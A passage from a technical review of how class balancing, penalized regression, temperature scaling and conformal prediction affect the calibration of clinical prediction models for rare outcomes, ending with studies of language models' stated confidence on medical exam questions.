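Balancing did not make up for this by improving ranking. The median AUROC was no higher with balancing than without it in any scenario. Undersampling often lowered it, especially with few cases and many predictors.

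SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, also pushed the calibration slope below 1. One likely reason is that SMOTE's artificial cases lie between real ones, so they are less extreme, more alike and easier to separate from non-cases. Another is that both methods make a handful of patients look like thousands. If developers tune a penalty by cross-validation (fitting to part of the data and checking on the rest), near-copies of the same patient end up in both parts, and the check understates overfitting.

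Re-estimating the intercept on the original training data brought the median intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except for an unpenalized model with 24 predictors. Undersampling had left only about 25 cases and 25 non-cases to fit that model, and separation was so common that the fit often failed.

The same study tested balancing on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian tumour, which was malignant in 20% of them. The AUROC was 0.79 or 0.80 with every method. The calibration intercept was about 0.05 on the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after balancing. At treatment thresholds of 30% and above, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so using them would have been worse than treating nobody. Lowering the unbalanced model's cutoff to the event fraction gave about the same sensitivity and specificity as balancing did.

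### Does the harm extend beyond regression?

Logistic regression is an easy case, because the shift affects only its intercept. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with six algorithms: logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests (which average many decision trees), XGBoost (which adds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors so far) and two methods with built-in undersampling, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble. They tested each algorithm without balancing and with undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE and a variant of SMOTE that afterwards deletes patients who resemble the opposite group. The 18 scenarios had event fractions of 2%, 20% or 50%.

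When 2% of patients had the condition, only the models trained without balancing had calibration intercepts centred on zero. The main scenario had 1,797 training patients, about 36 of them cases, and even these models were unreliable there because their calibration curves varied widely from one dataset to the next.

The effect of balancing on ranking depended on the algorithm. At an event fraction of 2%, every balancing method improved the c-index of support vector machines and random forests but worsened that of XGBoost and the two algorithms that already undersample. For logistic regression, undersampling worsened the c-index and the other balancing methods did not affect it.

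Carriero and colleagues then recalibrated every model and found that this often did not restore calibration. But they only added a constant to the log-odds, estimated on the validation patients themselves. This always sets the intercept to zero and can't change the slope. At an event fraction of 2%, oversampling, SMOTE and its variant had lowered the slopes, which made them worse for every algorithm except EasyEnsemble. The result shows that undoing the shift isn't enough for such models, but it leaves open whether recalibrating the slope as well would work.

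After recalibration, a few balanced models were slightly better than their unbalanced counterparts: support vector machines and random forests with undersampling, and random forests with oversampling. Oversampled random forests were often well calibrated even before recalibration. But in a test on real intensive-care records, where 17% of patients died within 90 days, all the balanced models overestimated risk, including oversampled random forests.

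### Ten clinical datasets

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained clinical models on ten datasets totalling 605,842 patients, changing only the balance of the training data. They invited developers of published models to retrain them. Across all models, the median change in AUROC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE.

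The table compares the calibration intercepts of four models with the shift that Bayes' rule predicts:

| Outcome and model | Event fraction | Predicted intercept | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.2 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.0 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
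| Obstructive coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.1 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.8 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |

Undersampling produced roughly the predicted shift in all four, and with logistic regression every method did. The shift was reversed in a sepsis model because it predicted survival, the common outcome (92.6%). Balancing made the predicted chance of survival far too low, with intercepts of about +2.5.

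One model did rank patients better after balancing. It was a random forest that predicted low blood glucose in intensive care, trained on a dataset of 3.7 million measurements, and undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. But its Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. Predicting the event rate of 1.85% for every measurement would have scored 0.018.

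Some comparisons are uninformative because the models were badly calibrated from the start. A logistic regression for cardiovascular death had a calibration intercept of −3.30 on its original data. Balancing 1:1 would produce about that value at the model's event fraction of roughly 3%, so its pipeline may already have corrected for imbalance. Andersen and colleagues also tested only 1:1 ratios, and a milder ratio would cause a smaller shift.

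### Models that don't take on the full shift

In the table, undersampling non-cases shifted gradient boosting's predictions of death in intensive care by the full amount, but oversampling cases apparently shifted them much less. This is probably because copies of a patient all have the same predictor values, so a flexible model can isolate them in a small region and still predict low risks elsewhere. Undersampling thins out non-cases across the whole range of predictor values, so it affects the model's predictions throughout.

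This would also explain why class weights seem to do little harm to calibration in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026). Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting on five mostly non-medical datasets. The average ECE was 0.052 on the original data, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. The forests grew each tree until every leaf contained only cases or only non-cases, and reweighting such a leaf doesn't change its predicted probability. Liu recommends class weights for calibrated probabilities, but the advice doesn't carry over to regression, where weights cause the full shift.

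*Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models*, a review protocol, cites evidence that weighted losses perform about as well as data balancing and could replace it. Developers who switch to weighted losses will still need to correct the predicted probabilities.

Liu's claim that SMOTE harms calibration only slightly is doubtful for rare conditions. In the one dataset with a rare outcome (34 cases, an event fraction of 1.4%), SMOTE raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.019, so the average gap between predicted and observed frequency was larger than the event fraction. Undersampling raised the ECE to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the tiny training set of about 50 observations, because another random sample of that size did equally badly. But that sample was also balanced, so it had the same shift in event fraction.

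If a model's predictions reflect only part of the shift, subtracting all of it overcorrects them. Liu applied the formula to gradient boosting after SMOTE, and the average ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096. On one dataset it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing the features of the cases, which breaks the formula's assumption. Overcorrection probably also contributed, at least on that dataset, where the error was small before the correction. A correction learned from held-out data at the original event fraction lowered the average ECE to 0.026.

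The formula can give inconsistent results with random forests even after plain undersampling, where its assumption holds. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, studied wildfires in part of Alberta, where fires occurred in 0.06% of their observations. They trained random forests on data that kept between 1% and 10% of the non-events, then applied the formula. The predicted total number of fires should not depend on that percentage or on how many predictors each tree considers at a split, but the highest total was more than 40% above the lowest.

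Part of the reason is that the correction magnifies small differences near the top of the scale. In simulated data, two balanced forests that differed only in the number of predictors considered at each split gave highest predictions of 95.2% and 98.4%. After correction these became 37% and 65%, widening the gap from about 3 percentage points to 28.

Developers who undersampled usually still have the full dataset and can use it to estimate the correction. A common choice is Platt scaling, a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's output. Phelps and colleagues prove that this method can't correct even a perfect model if the output is a probability. The regression should use the model's log-odds instead, because the true log-odds are a straight-line function of the model's log-odds but not of its probabilities.

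### The case for resampling

Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023) judged resampling more favourably in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*. They predicted unplanned readmission within 30 days for 7,570 urology patients, 10% of whom were readmitted. Resampling improved most of their metrics. The AUROC of a random forest rose from 0.82 to 0.93 with SMOTE and to 0.96 with ADASYN, a related method, and its sensitivity rose from 8% to around 90%. They acknowledge that the resampled models overestimated risk, but argue that such models can still be useful for tasks that only require separating low-risk from high-risk patients.

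That argument is sound if the ranking really improves, but the reported gains probably come from testing on resampled data. After undersampling, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.77 and found 66% of readmissions, and 70% of its positive predictions were correct. These results require a specificity of only 72% if half the test patients were readmitted, but 97% if 10% were, which is hard to reconcile with that AUROC.

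Undersampling, which creates no artificial patients, left the random forest's AUROC at 0.83. The large gains came with synthetic cases, mainly in flexible models that could recognize near-copies of their training cases. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well the resampled models would rank new patients. The Brier scores mostly rose, meaning they got worse, although the abstract lists their change among the improvements.

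In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues derived a plug-in estimator that corrects the miscalibrated predictions of models trained on randomly balanced data. In simulations and in data from the International Stroke Trial, the corrected models were generally much better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and had the same AUROC. The correction helps anyone who has only a balanced model, but it isn't a reason to balance. Piccininni and colleagues conclude that random resampling is hard to justify when the aim is calibrated predictions.

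Published claims of good calibration after balancing should be checked. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* reports strong calibration for a model of *E. coli* infection trained on undersampled data, with an event fraction of 7.9%. Balancing at that event fraction should raise the predicted log-odds by about 2.5, so the model can be well calibrated for real patients only if something later removed the shift. The article also notes that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, requires developers to justify resampling and recalibration.

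### Ridge regression

Penalized fitting leaves the data alone and changes what the model maximizes. Ridge regression maximizes

log-likelihood − λ × (sum of the squared coefficients)

A larger λ pulls the coefficients closer to zero and the predictions closer to the event fraction, which counteracts the excess spread indicated by a calibration slope below 1. The penalty usually leaves out the intercept, so the average prediction still equals the event fraction in the training data. Developers standardize the predictors first, because otherwise the penalty would depend on whether they recorded height in metres or centimetres.

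The value of λ has to be chosen from the data. Puhr and colleagues chose it by minimizing a version of Akaike's information criterion, which balances a model's fit against its complexity. Cross-validation is the common alternative.

### Firth's penalty and its two repairs

Firth's penalty instead removes most of the small-sample bias in the coefficients and gives finite estimates even under separation. It multiplies the likelihood by the Jeffreys prior, which is largest when every predicted probability is 50%, so it pulls predictions towards 50%. For a rare condition, this usually raises them.

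The fit is equivalent to adding artificial patients. Firth's method copies each real patient twice, once as a case and once as a non-case, and gives the copies small weights. With p predictors, the weights add up to (p + 1)/2 extra cases and as many extra non-cases. With k real cases among N patients, the average prediction becomes approximately

(k + (p + 1)/2) / (N + p + 1)

With ten predictors and 30 cases among 3,000 patients, the penalty in effect adds 11 artificial patients, half of them cases, which raises the event fraction from 1% to 35.5/3,011, or 1.18%. In their simulations of this setting, Puhr and colleagues found an average overestimate of 18%. Class balancing also moves the event fraction toward 50%, but the shift here is much smaller.

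They proposed two corrections. FLIC (Firth-type logistic regression with intercept correction) keeps Firth's coefficients and re-estimates only the intercept, so that the average prediction matches the event fraction again. FLAC (Firth-type logistic regression with added covariate) keeps the artificial patients but adds a variable that marks them as artificial. This variable accounts for the artificial patients' higher event fraction, and predictions for real patients leave it out.

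For example, suppose 5 of 100 patients without a risk factor have the condition, as does 1 of 5 patients with the risk factor.

| Method | Risk without the factor | Risk with the factor | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.0% | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| Firth | 5.4% | 25.0% | 6.4% |
| FLIC | 4.9% | 22.8% | 5.7% |
| FLAC | 5.2% | 16.8% | 5.7% |

Both methods correct the average predicted risk, but FLIC still gives the high-risk group a higher risk than maximum likelihood does. FLAC moves that group's predicted risk towards the average, which is safer when the estimate is based on a single case.

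The simulations with 30 expected cases among 3,000 patients gave the following results. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across the simulated datasets, and the last column is the root mean squared error of the predicted risks, in percentage points.

| Method | Slope, weaker predictors | Slope, stronger predictors | Error, weaker predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.51 (0.17) | 0.85 (0.20) | 0.84 |
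| Firth | 0.45 (0.14) | 0.78 (0.16) | 0.97 |
| FLIC | 0.52 (0.17) | 0.88 (0.21) | 0.82 |
| FLAC | 0.58 (0.20) | 0.97 (0.25) | 0.75 |
| Ridge | 1.35 (0.81) | 1.11 (0.40) | 0.60 |

Unmodified Firth regression is the worst choice here for predicting risks. FLIC removes Firth's bias but is barely better than maximum likelihood. FLAC has a calibration slope close to 1 when the predictors are strong, but it remains overconfident when they are weak. If a model with a slope of 0.58 is correct when it predicts a 1% risk, the actual risk when it predicts 50% is about 13%.

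### Shrinkage is unstable when cases are few

Ridge regression had the smallest prediction error in 44 of the 45 scenarios that Puhr and colleagues simulated, but its calibration slope varied widely. With weaker predictors and 30 cases, the average slope was 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.81. If a model's predictions of 1% are correct, a predicted risk of 10% would correspond to an actual risk of about 20% at the average slope, and of less than 4% at a slope one standard deviation lower. A developer has only one dataset and can't tell from the average slope which of these errors it will produce.

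The instability arises because the same few cases determine both the coefficients and the penalty. Strong chance associations distort the tuning, as they do the slope estimate S, and lead to a small λ when the model needs the most shrinkage. When chance associations are weak, tuning can produce a λ so large that every prediction is close to the event fraction. The slope is then very large, because tiny differences in prediction correspond to real differences in risk. Such a model avoids false alarms but fails to identify the patients at high risk.

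Calibration improves quickly with more cases. With 150 expected cases among 3,000 patients and the same weaker predictors, ridge had an average calibration slope of 1.05, with a standard deviation of 0.24. FLAC varied less than ridge at every sample size, but its slope was still only 0.88.

Puhr and colleagues recommend ridge for researchers who need only accurate predictions, and FLAC or a similar weak penalty for those who also need valid confidence intervals for the coefficients. They compared the methods on 440 heart-surgery patients, 16 of whom had complications where surgeons had inserted tubes into a blood vessel. For a typical patient who had conventional surgery, the predicted risks ranged only from 6.1% to 8.2% across the methods. The methods differed far more on the patients at highest risk. King and Zeng's correction gave one patient who had no complication a risk of 33.9%, while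 ridge gave the narrowest range of predictions. Sixteen cases are too few to show which of those high predictions is right.

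## Rare findings in medical image classifiers

Image classifiers that choose among several diagnoses can have too few images of the rare ones, just as regression models for a single condition can have too few cases. HAM10000, a widely used public collection of magnified skin photographs, has 10,015 images in seven classes. Of these, 6,705 show ordinary moles (nevi), 1,113 show melanomas and only 115 show dermatofibromas, which are harmless nodules.

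### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of the network computes one score for each diagnosis. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of diagnosis k = exp(score of k) / (sum of exp(score) over all diagnoses)

Suppose an image scores 6 for nevus, 3 for melanoma and 1 for dermatofibroma. The exponentials of these scores are 403, 20 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 95%, 5% and 0.6%. The difference between two scores is the log-odds of one diagnosis against the other. Chest X-ray models, which may have to report several findings in one image, usually convert each score to a probability separately, as logistic regression does.

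### Confident errors in both directions

A classifier trained on unaltered data learns how common each diagnosis is. HAM10000 has 58 times as many nevi as dermatofibromas, so the log-odds favor nevus over dermatofibroma by about 4.1 before the image contributes any evidence. This prior is correct in a clinic with the same mix of patients. But the 115 dermatofibroma images show only some of the ways a dermatofibroma can look. If a new one looks different, the network finds little evidence to outweigh the prior and may classify it as a nevus with near certainty.

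Overall accuracy can hide errors on rare findings. In *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a baseline network classified 81% of HAM10000 test images correctly, but its average accuracy across the seven diagnoses, weighted equally, was 64%. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Long-tailed Medical Diagnosis with Relation-aware Representation Learning and Iterative Classifier Calibration*, trace the problem to both the features a network learns from few images and its final layer. By "classifier calibration" they mean retraining that layer on balanced data, not making probabilities match observed frequencies.

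A classifier can also mistake common cases for a rare finding. A network that has memorized a few dozen images may rely on a feature they share by accident. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung), which was relatively rare in their training data. They then mapped which parts of the X-ray drove one network's confident predictions. The upper right lung dominated in 15 of 18 correct detections and in all 8 false alarms. The network had apparently learned where a pneumothorax tends to be, though 26 heat maps are weak evidence.

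Balanced training makes a classifier more likely to mistake other conditions for a rare one. Pathirana, Munasinghe and Alwis (2026), in *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion*, used both class weights and extra sampling of rare classes on HAM10000. Their model found 200 of the 222 melanomas in the test set, but it also misclassified 77 other lesions as melanoma.

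A lack of normal tissue examples may have a similar effect. *Deep Learning Optimisation Strategies for Uveal Melanoma Detection Using Ultra-Widefield Photography* describes a detector for a rare eye cancer. Adding images of healthy eyes to the training data improved both its discrimination and calibration, while including more of the area around each lesion improved only discrimination.

### Temperature scaling

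Temperature scaling divides every score by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. Developers choose T on held-out images by minimizing the log loss. With T = 2, the scores in the example become 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 77%, 17% and 6%. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. The order of the diagnoses stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Because the method has only one parameter, it needs few images.

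Temperature scaling can inflate the predicted probabilities of rare diagnoses. As the temperature T grows, the probabilities of all diagnoses approach the same value, which is one in seven for HAM10000. In the example, T = 2 raised the predicted probability of dermatofibroma tenfold. Firth's penalty inflates rare risks in a similar way.

A single temperature fitted to all classes also depends mostly on the common ones, because every image counts equally in the log loss. In a set of 1,000 predictions, for example, 950 might be for common diagnoses and calibrated, while the other 50 are for a rare diagnosis, with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy. At that confidence, 45 of the 50 should be correct, but only 30 are. This shortfall of 15 produces a calibration error of 0.30 for the rare diagnosis but only 0.015 across all 1,000 predictions.

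Suppose also that the common predictions all have 95% confidence and that the classifier chooses between two diagnoses for each image. Lowering the rare-class confidence to 60% would require a temperature of 5.4, which would also lower the common predictions from 95% to 63%. The temperature that minimizes the log loss is only 1.08. It lowers the rare-class confidence from 90% to 88% and leaves the common predictions slightly underconfident, at 94%.

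The fitted temperature can also be below 1. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) reports temperatures of about 0.25 to 0.40 for networks that classify cervical cells. Training had oversampled the rare classes, which probably made the networks underconfident. Temperature scaling worked well on average, reducing one network's ECE from 0.073 to 0.004. But a temperature below 1 raises confidence in every prediction, including those in any class where the model is already overconfident.

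Zhang and colleagues tested whether a temperature fitted at one hospital improves calibration at another. They fitted temperatures of 0.75 to 0.82 on 202 X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, then applied them to more than 1,700 X-rays from elsewhere. For one pneumothorax model, average confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.833 to 0.864. Any temperature below 1 must have this effect, because it raises all confidences and leaves the same answers wrong, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as a safety problem. The ECE is more informative, and it barely changed in any of their four comparisons, so the fitted temperatures did not help at the new sites.

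The labels can also bias the temperature. When experts disagree about an image, datasets usually record the majority diagnosis. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that fitting to these majority labels gives too low a temperature, because the log loss favours confident predictions even on images that divide the experts. In their artificial example, temperature scaling reduced the error measured against majority labels from 0.033 to 0.011, but raised the error measured against the full spread of opinions from 0.063 to 0.096. Their two tests on skin images used simulated disagreement, so the size of the effect among real dermatologists is uncertain.

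### Calibration error for one diagnosis at a time

Two common ways to calculate class-wise calibration error can give very different impressions of a rare class. The top-label version compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on only the images it called dermatofibroma, which gives the 0.30 in the example above. The one-vs-rest version uses every image and compares the predicted probability of dermatofibroma with how often it occurs. Nearly all images show something else and have a predicted probability near zero, so the one-vs-rest error of a rare class is small almost by construction.

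Pathirana and colleagues report one-vs-rest errors for each diagnosis after temperature scaling with T = 2.5. These are four of their seven classes:

| Diagnosis | Test images | Precision | Sensitivity | One-vs-rest ECE | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 1,363 | 98% | 93% | 0.057 | 0.20 |
| Melanoma | 222 | 72% | 90% | 0.044 | 0.26 |
| Actinic keratosis | 68 | 91% | 91% | 0.005 | 0.45 |
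| Dermatofibroma | 22 | 95% | 91% | 0.002 | 0.74 |

Dermatofibroma has the lowest one-vs-rest ECE of the four. But a model that gave every image a 0% probability of dermatofibroma would have an ECE of only 22/2,014, or 0.011, which is also lower than the ECE for melanoma.

The log loss, which depends on the probability given to the correct diagnosis, suggests the opposite. The model correctly classified 20 of the 22 dermatofibromas, mostly with high confidence, so the two it missed must account for most of the loss. A rough calculation suggests that it gave dermatofibroma a probability of about 0.1% for those two images, even after a temperature of 2.5 softened its predictions. Two images are too few to establish a rate, but the one-vs-rest figure conceals confident errors of this kind.

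Pathirana and colleagues report an average confidence of 84% for melanoma, while 72% of the melanoma predictions were correct. If that average covers the images the model classified as melanoma, the model's confidence was 12 percentage points too high.

### More flexible corrections

Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, let the temperature vary from image to image. Their method, QaTS, finds the share q of calibration images on which the model was no more confident than on the new one, then sets

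T = a × (1 − q) + b

The held-out images determine a and b, which are both positive. The least confident predictions get the highest temperature.

Vector scaling gives each diagnosis its own multiplier and its own constant. *CalibCause* (2026) compares it with a single temperature for grading diabetic eye disease. *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026) lets the temperature vary across the image, for a network that marks which pixels belong to a lesion. The overall ECEs were:

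| Images | Uncorrected | One temperature | Flexible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, 100 classes (QaTS) | 0.486 | 0.443 | 0.051 |
| Medical images, average of 11 datasets (QaTS) | 0.075 | 0.069 | 0.036 |
| Diabetic eye disease, five models (vector scaling) | 0.17–0.27 | 0.055–0.149 | 0.025–0.036 |
| Breast ultrasound, all pixels (location-specific) | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.010 |

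The largest improvement was on CIFAR-100-LT, a set of everyday photographs made by removing images from a standard collection so that the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. The size of that improvement is also uncertain. When bins hold equal numbers of images, Chakraborty and colleagues report an error of 0.288 instead of 0.443 for the same temperature-scaled network, although the other two figures hardly change. On HAM10000, the ECE of the same type of network was 0.078 uncorrected, 0.070 with one temperature and 0.018 with QaTS.

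These QaTS results are averages over all classes, and there is reason to doubt that the method fixes calibration for the rare ones. Its temperature depends on confidence, not diagnosis, so it adjusts rare-class and common-class predictions in the same way when both have 90% confidence. It also softens the most confident predictions least, including confident misclassifications of a dermatofibroma as a nevus. Vector scaling can adjust each diagnosis differently, but it has to estimate the parameters for a rare diagnosis from very few images.

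The ultrasound study reports calibration error separately for lesions, the rare part of its data. The overall error of 0.020 mostly reflects background pixels, which are easy to classify. Within lesions the error was about 0.17, and location-specific temperatures halved it to 0.081. These errors are for pixel probabilities, so they are weak evidence about the calibration of a diagnosis.

The correction that works best on one dataset may not work best on another. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven approaches by overall ECE on eye, tissue and chest images, then ranked them again on images from other sources. Across 30 comparisons, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.06.

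### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single diagnosis with a set of diagnoses, such as "nevus or melanoma", that includes the right one with a stated frequency, called the coverage. For 90% coverage, a developer sets aside n labelled images and calculates a score for each, for example 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. The developer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position 0.90 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 images, this is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

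This works even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, because a new image from the same population is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction holds only on average over all patients. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025), whose main example is plant photographs, points out that overall coverage is an average of each class's coverage, weighted by prevalence. If a diagnosis accounts for 2% of images, the prediction sets can omit it every time it is correct and still reach 95% overall coverage by including the correct diagnosis for 97% of the other images.

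Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested conformal prediction sets on HAM10000 with 500 calibration images. The sets met the overall coverage guarantee, but they covered nevi more often than the guaranteed rate and every other diagnosis, including melanoma, less often. Coverage therefore falls if the model is used in a clinic that sees fewer nevi. They also warn that the sets can be useless when there are few classes, because a set containing both "benign" and "malignant" is always right but gives a doctor no information.

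The obvious remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each diagnosis, using only images of that diagnosis. This takes at least 9 calibration images per diagnosis for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%. With 8 images and a 90% target, the threshold's rank among the scores is 0.90 × 9, or 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only 8 scores. The threshold must then be infinite to guarantee coverage, so the diagnosis goes into every patient's set. Dermatofibromas make up 1.15% of HAM10000, so a random sample would need about 780 images to include 9 of them on average, and about 1,650 to include 19. The 500 images in the study by Mehrtens and colleagues would include about six.

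Even with 9 images, the guarantee is unreliable, because the threshold is the worst of the nine scores. The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, and in one set in ten the true coverage would be below 77%.

Several methods attempt a compromise, but they have been tested mostly on everyday or plant photographs. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) notes that separate thresholds are noisy for small classes and often produce very large sets, and describes earlier work that pools similar classes. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) targets the average of the classes' coverage rates, weighting each class equally. This protects rare classes better than the usual guarantee, but with seven diagnoses the average can be 95% while one diagnosis has only 65%. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tries to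 set thresholds for classes without calibration images, and reports failures on long-tailed data.

### Rare-class undercoverage in vision-language models

A vision-language model can classify an image by scoring how well it matches each of several written descriptions, such as "a dermoscopic image showing melanoma". Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, tested conformal prediction on four such models without retraining them. They set the thresholds using 2,050 images from HAM10000, aiming for 95% coverage. They then tested on 6,026 images from ISIC 2019, which cover the same seven diagnoses, and 2,106 ordinary clinical photographs from PAD-UFES-20, which cover five.

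The LCP-VLM method gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the image being classified. With the model BiomedCLIP, its sets of possible diagnoses included the correct one for 96.4% of the ISIC 2019 images but only 77.0% of those showing actinic keratosis, a precancerous lesion. In one case of actinic keratosis confirmed by tissue examination, the set contained two diagnoses, both wrong.

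Akhtar and Tanveer's method, CALCoDe, uses separate validation images to identify vulnerable diagnoses, meaning those with coverage below 90% or fewer than 10 images. For each, it calculates a class-specific threshold and uses either that or the ordinary threshold, whichever is more lenient. It also refers images to a doctor if they differ too much from the calibration data.

The table gives averages over the four models on ISIC 2019. The last column, added for comparison, shows the coverage each diagnosis would have if sets of the same average size contained diagnoses picked at random.

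| Method | Overall coverage | Coverage of the worst class | Diagnoses per set, out of 7 | Coverage of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | 92.7% | 44.0% | 5.95 | 85% |
| Separate threshold for each class | 93.8% | 80.9% | 6.08 | 87% |
| LCP-VLM | 97.3% | 86.4% | 6.45 | 92% |
| CALCoDe | 98.9% | 97.0% | 6.71 | 96% |

CALCoDe was the only method to reach 95% coverage for the worst class with every model and in both collections. But its average set listed nearly all seven diagnoses, and it referred another 13% of images to a doctor. Its worst-class coverage was only about one percentage point higher than that of random sets of the same size. The other three methods did worse than random sets for their worst class. CALCoDe's result was more useful with BiomedCLIP, where sets averaging 6.27 diagnoses gave 97.0% worst-class coverage, against 90% for random sets,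 although it referred 20% of images.

On the clinical photographs, CALCoDe's sets contained an average of 4.99 of the five diagnoses. Akhtar and Tanveer conclude that no correction applied afterwards can separate diagnoses that the model does not distinguish.

They also found that the diagnosis with the worst coverage changed with the model and the source of the images, and that rarity in the calibration data did not reliably identify it. Methods that protect classes according to their frequency can therefore protect the wrong ones. The separate thresholds also fell short, because their guarantee assumes that new images of a diagnosis come from the same population as the calibration images. Neither collection met that condition, so even the coverage CALCoDe achieved there might not be reproduced at another hospital.

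## Rare diseases and the confidence language models report

A large language model, such as GPT-5 or Claude, generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. A doctor can paste in a case description and ask for a diagnosis, even if nobody trained the model specifically to detect the patient's disease. This is attractive for rare diseases, which often have too few cases to train a dedicated classifier. But no part of the model's output directly represents a patient's risk, so users have to obtain a probability another way.

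### Three ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a language model's confidence is to prompt it for a diagnosis and a confidence between 0% and 100%. This stated confidence is not calculated from counts of patients. The model learned to write such numbers from text and from later training on which answers people or graders preferred, so "90%" may just be a number that usually follows a plausible diagnosis.

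Researchers can also read the probabilities that the model's softmax assigns to every possible next token at each step. If the prompt asks whether the patient has sepsis and offers "A. Yes" and "B. No", the probabilities of "A" and "B" give an estimate. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024) explain in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* that this estimate is not a risk of sepsis, because the model's probabilities describe sequences of tokens, not clinical outcomes. Medical journals also publish many reports of unusual cases, so how often a disease appears in text is a poor guide to how often it appears in a clinic.

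The third method, sample consistency, is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. If 16 of 20 answers name the same diagnosis, the agreement is 80%. The answers differ because the software picks each token at random according to its probability. A temperature setting, which works like temperature scaling, controls how much they differ. Because agreement measures only the spread of the model's own answers, a model that mistakes a rare disease for the same common one every time has 100% agreement.

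A confidence level that is justified on an exam question can be far too high in a clinic. Suppose a rare disease is one of four equally likely answer options, so its probability starts at 25%. If the patient's findings are 100 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, Bayes' rule raises this to 97%. In a population where 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, the same findings raise the probability to only 9%.

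### Stated confidence on exam questions

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar et al., 2025) tested 12 models from 2024 or earlier on 655 questions from medical licensing exams, each in three wordings. The models had to divide 100 percentage points of confidence among four options. According to the abstract, average confidence differed by only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points between right and wrong answers. The averages in the results table instead give a range of 0.4 to 5.9 points, and four of the 12 models were more confident when wrong. GPT-4o averaged 64% when right and 59% when wrong.

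A model's average confidence can match its accuracy even if its confidence is barely higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Qwen2-72B answered 58% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 58%, but its confidence averaged 59% on correct answers and 56% on wrong ones. For other models, even the average confidence was far from the accuracy. Mixtral-8×7B was overconfident, with 84% confidence and 51% accuracy, while GPT-4o was underconfident, with 63% confidence and 74% accuracy.

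*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, August 2026) reported results for five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The researchers first asked the questions normally, then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Accuracy, normal questions | Stated confidence, normal questions | Chose "insufficient information" after removal | Stated confidence after removal | Wrong with high confidence after removal |
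|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 71% | 90% | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 75% | 91% | 16% | 97% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B (2024) | 50% | 99% | 24% | almost 100% | 76% |

The last column gives the share of all 500 questions that a model answered wrongly with a confidence of about 80% or more.

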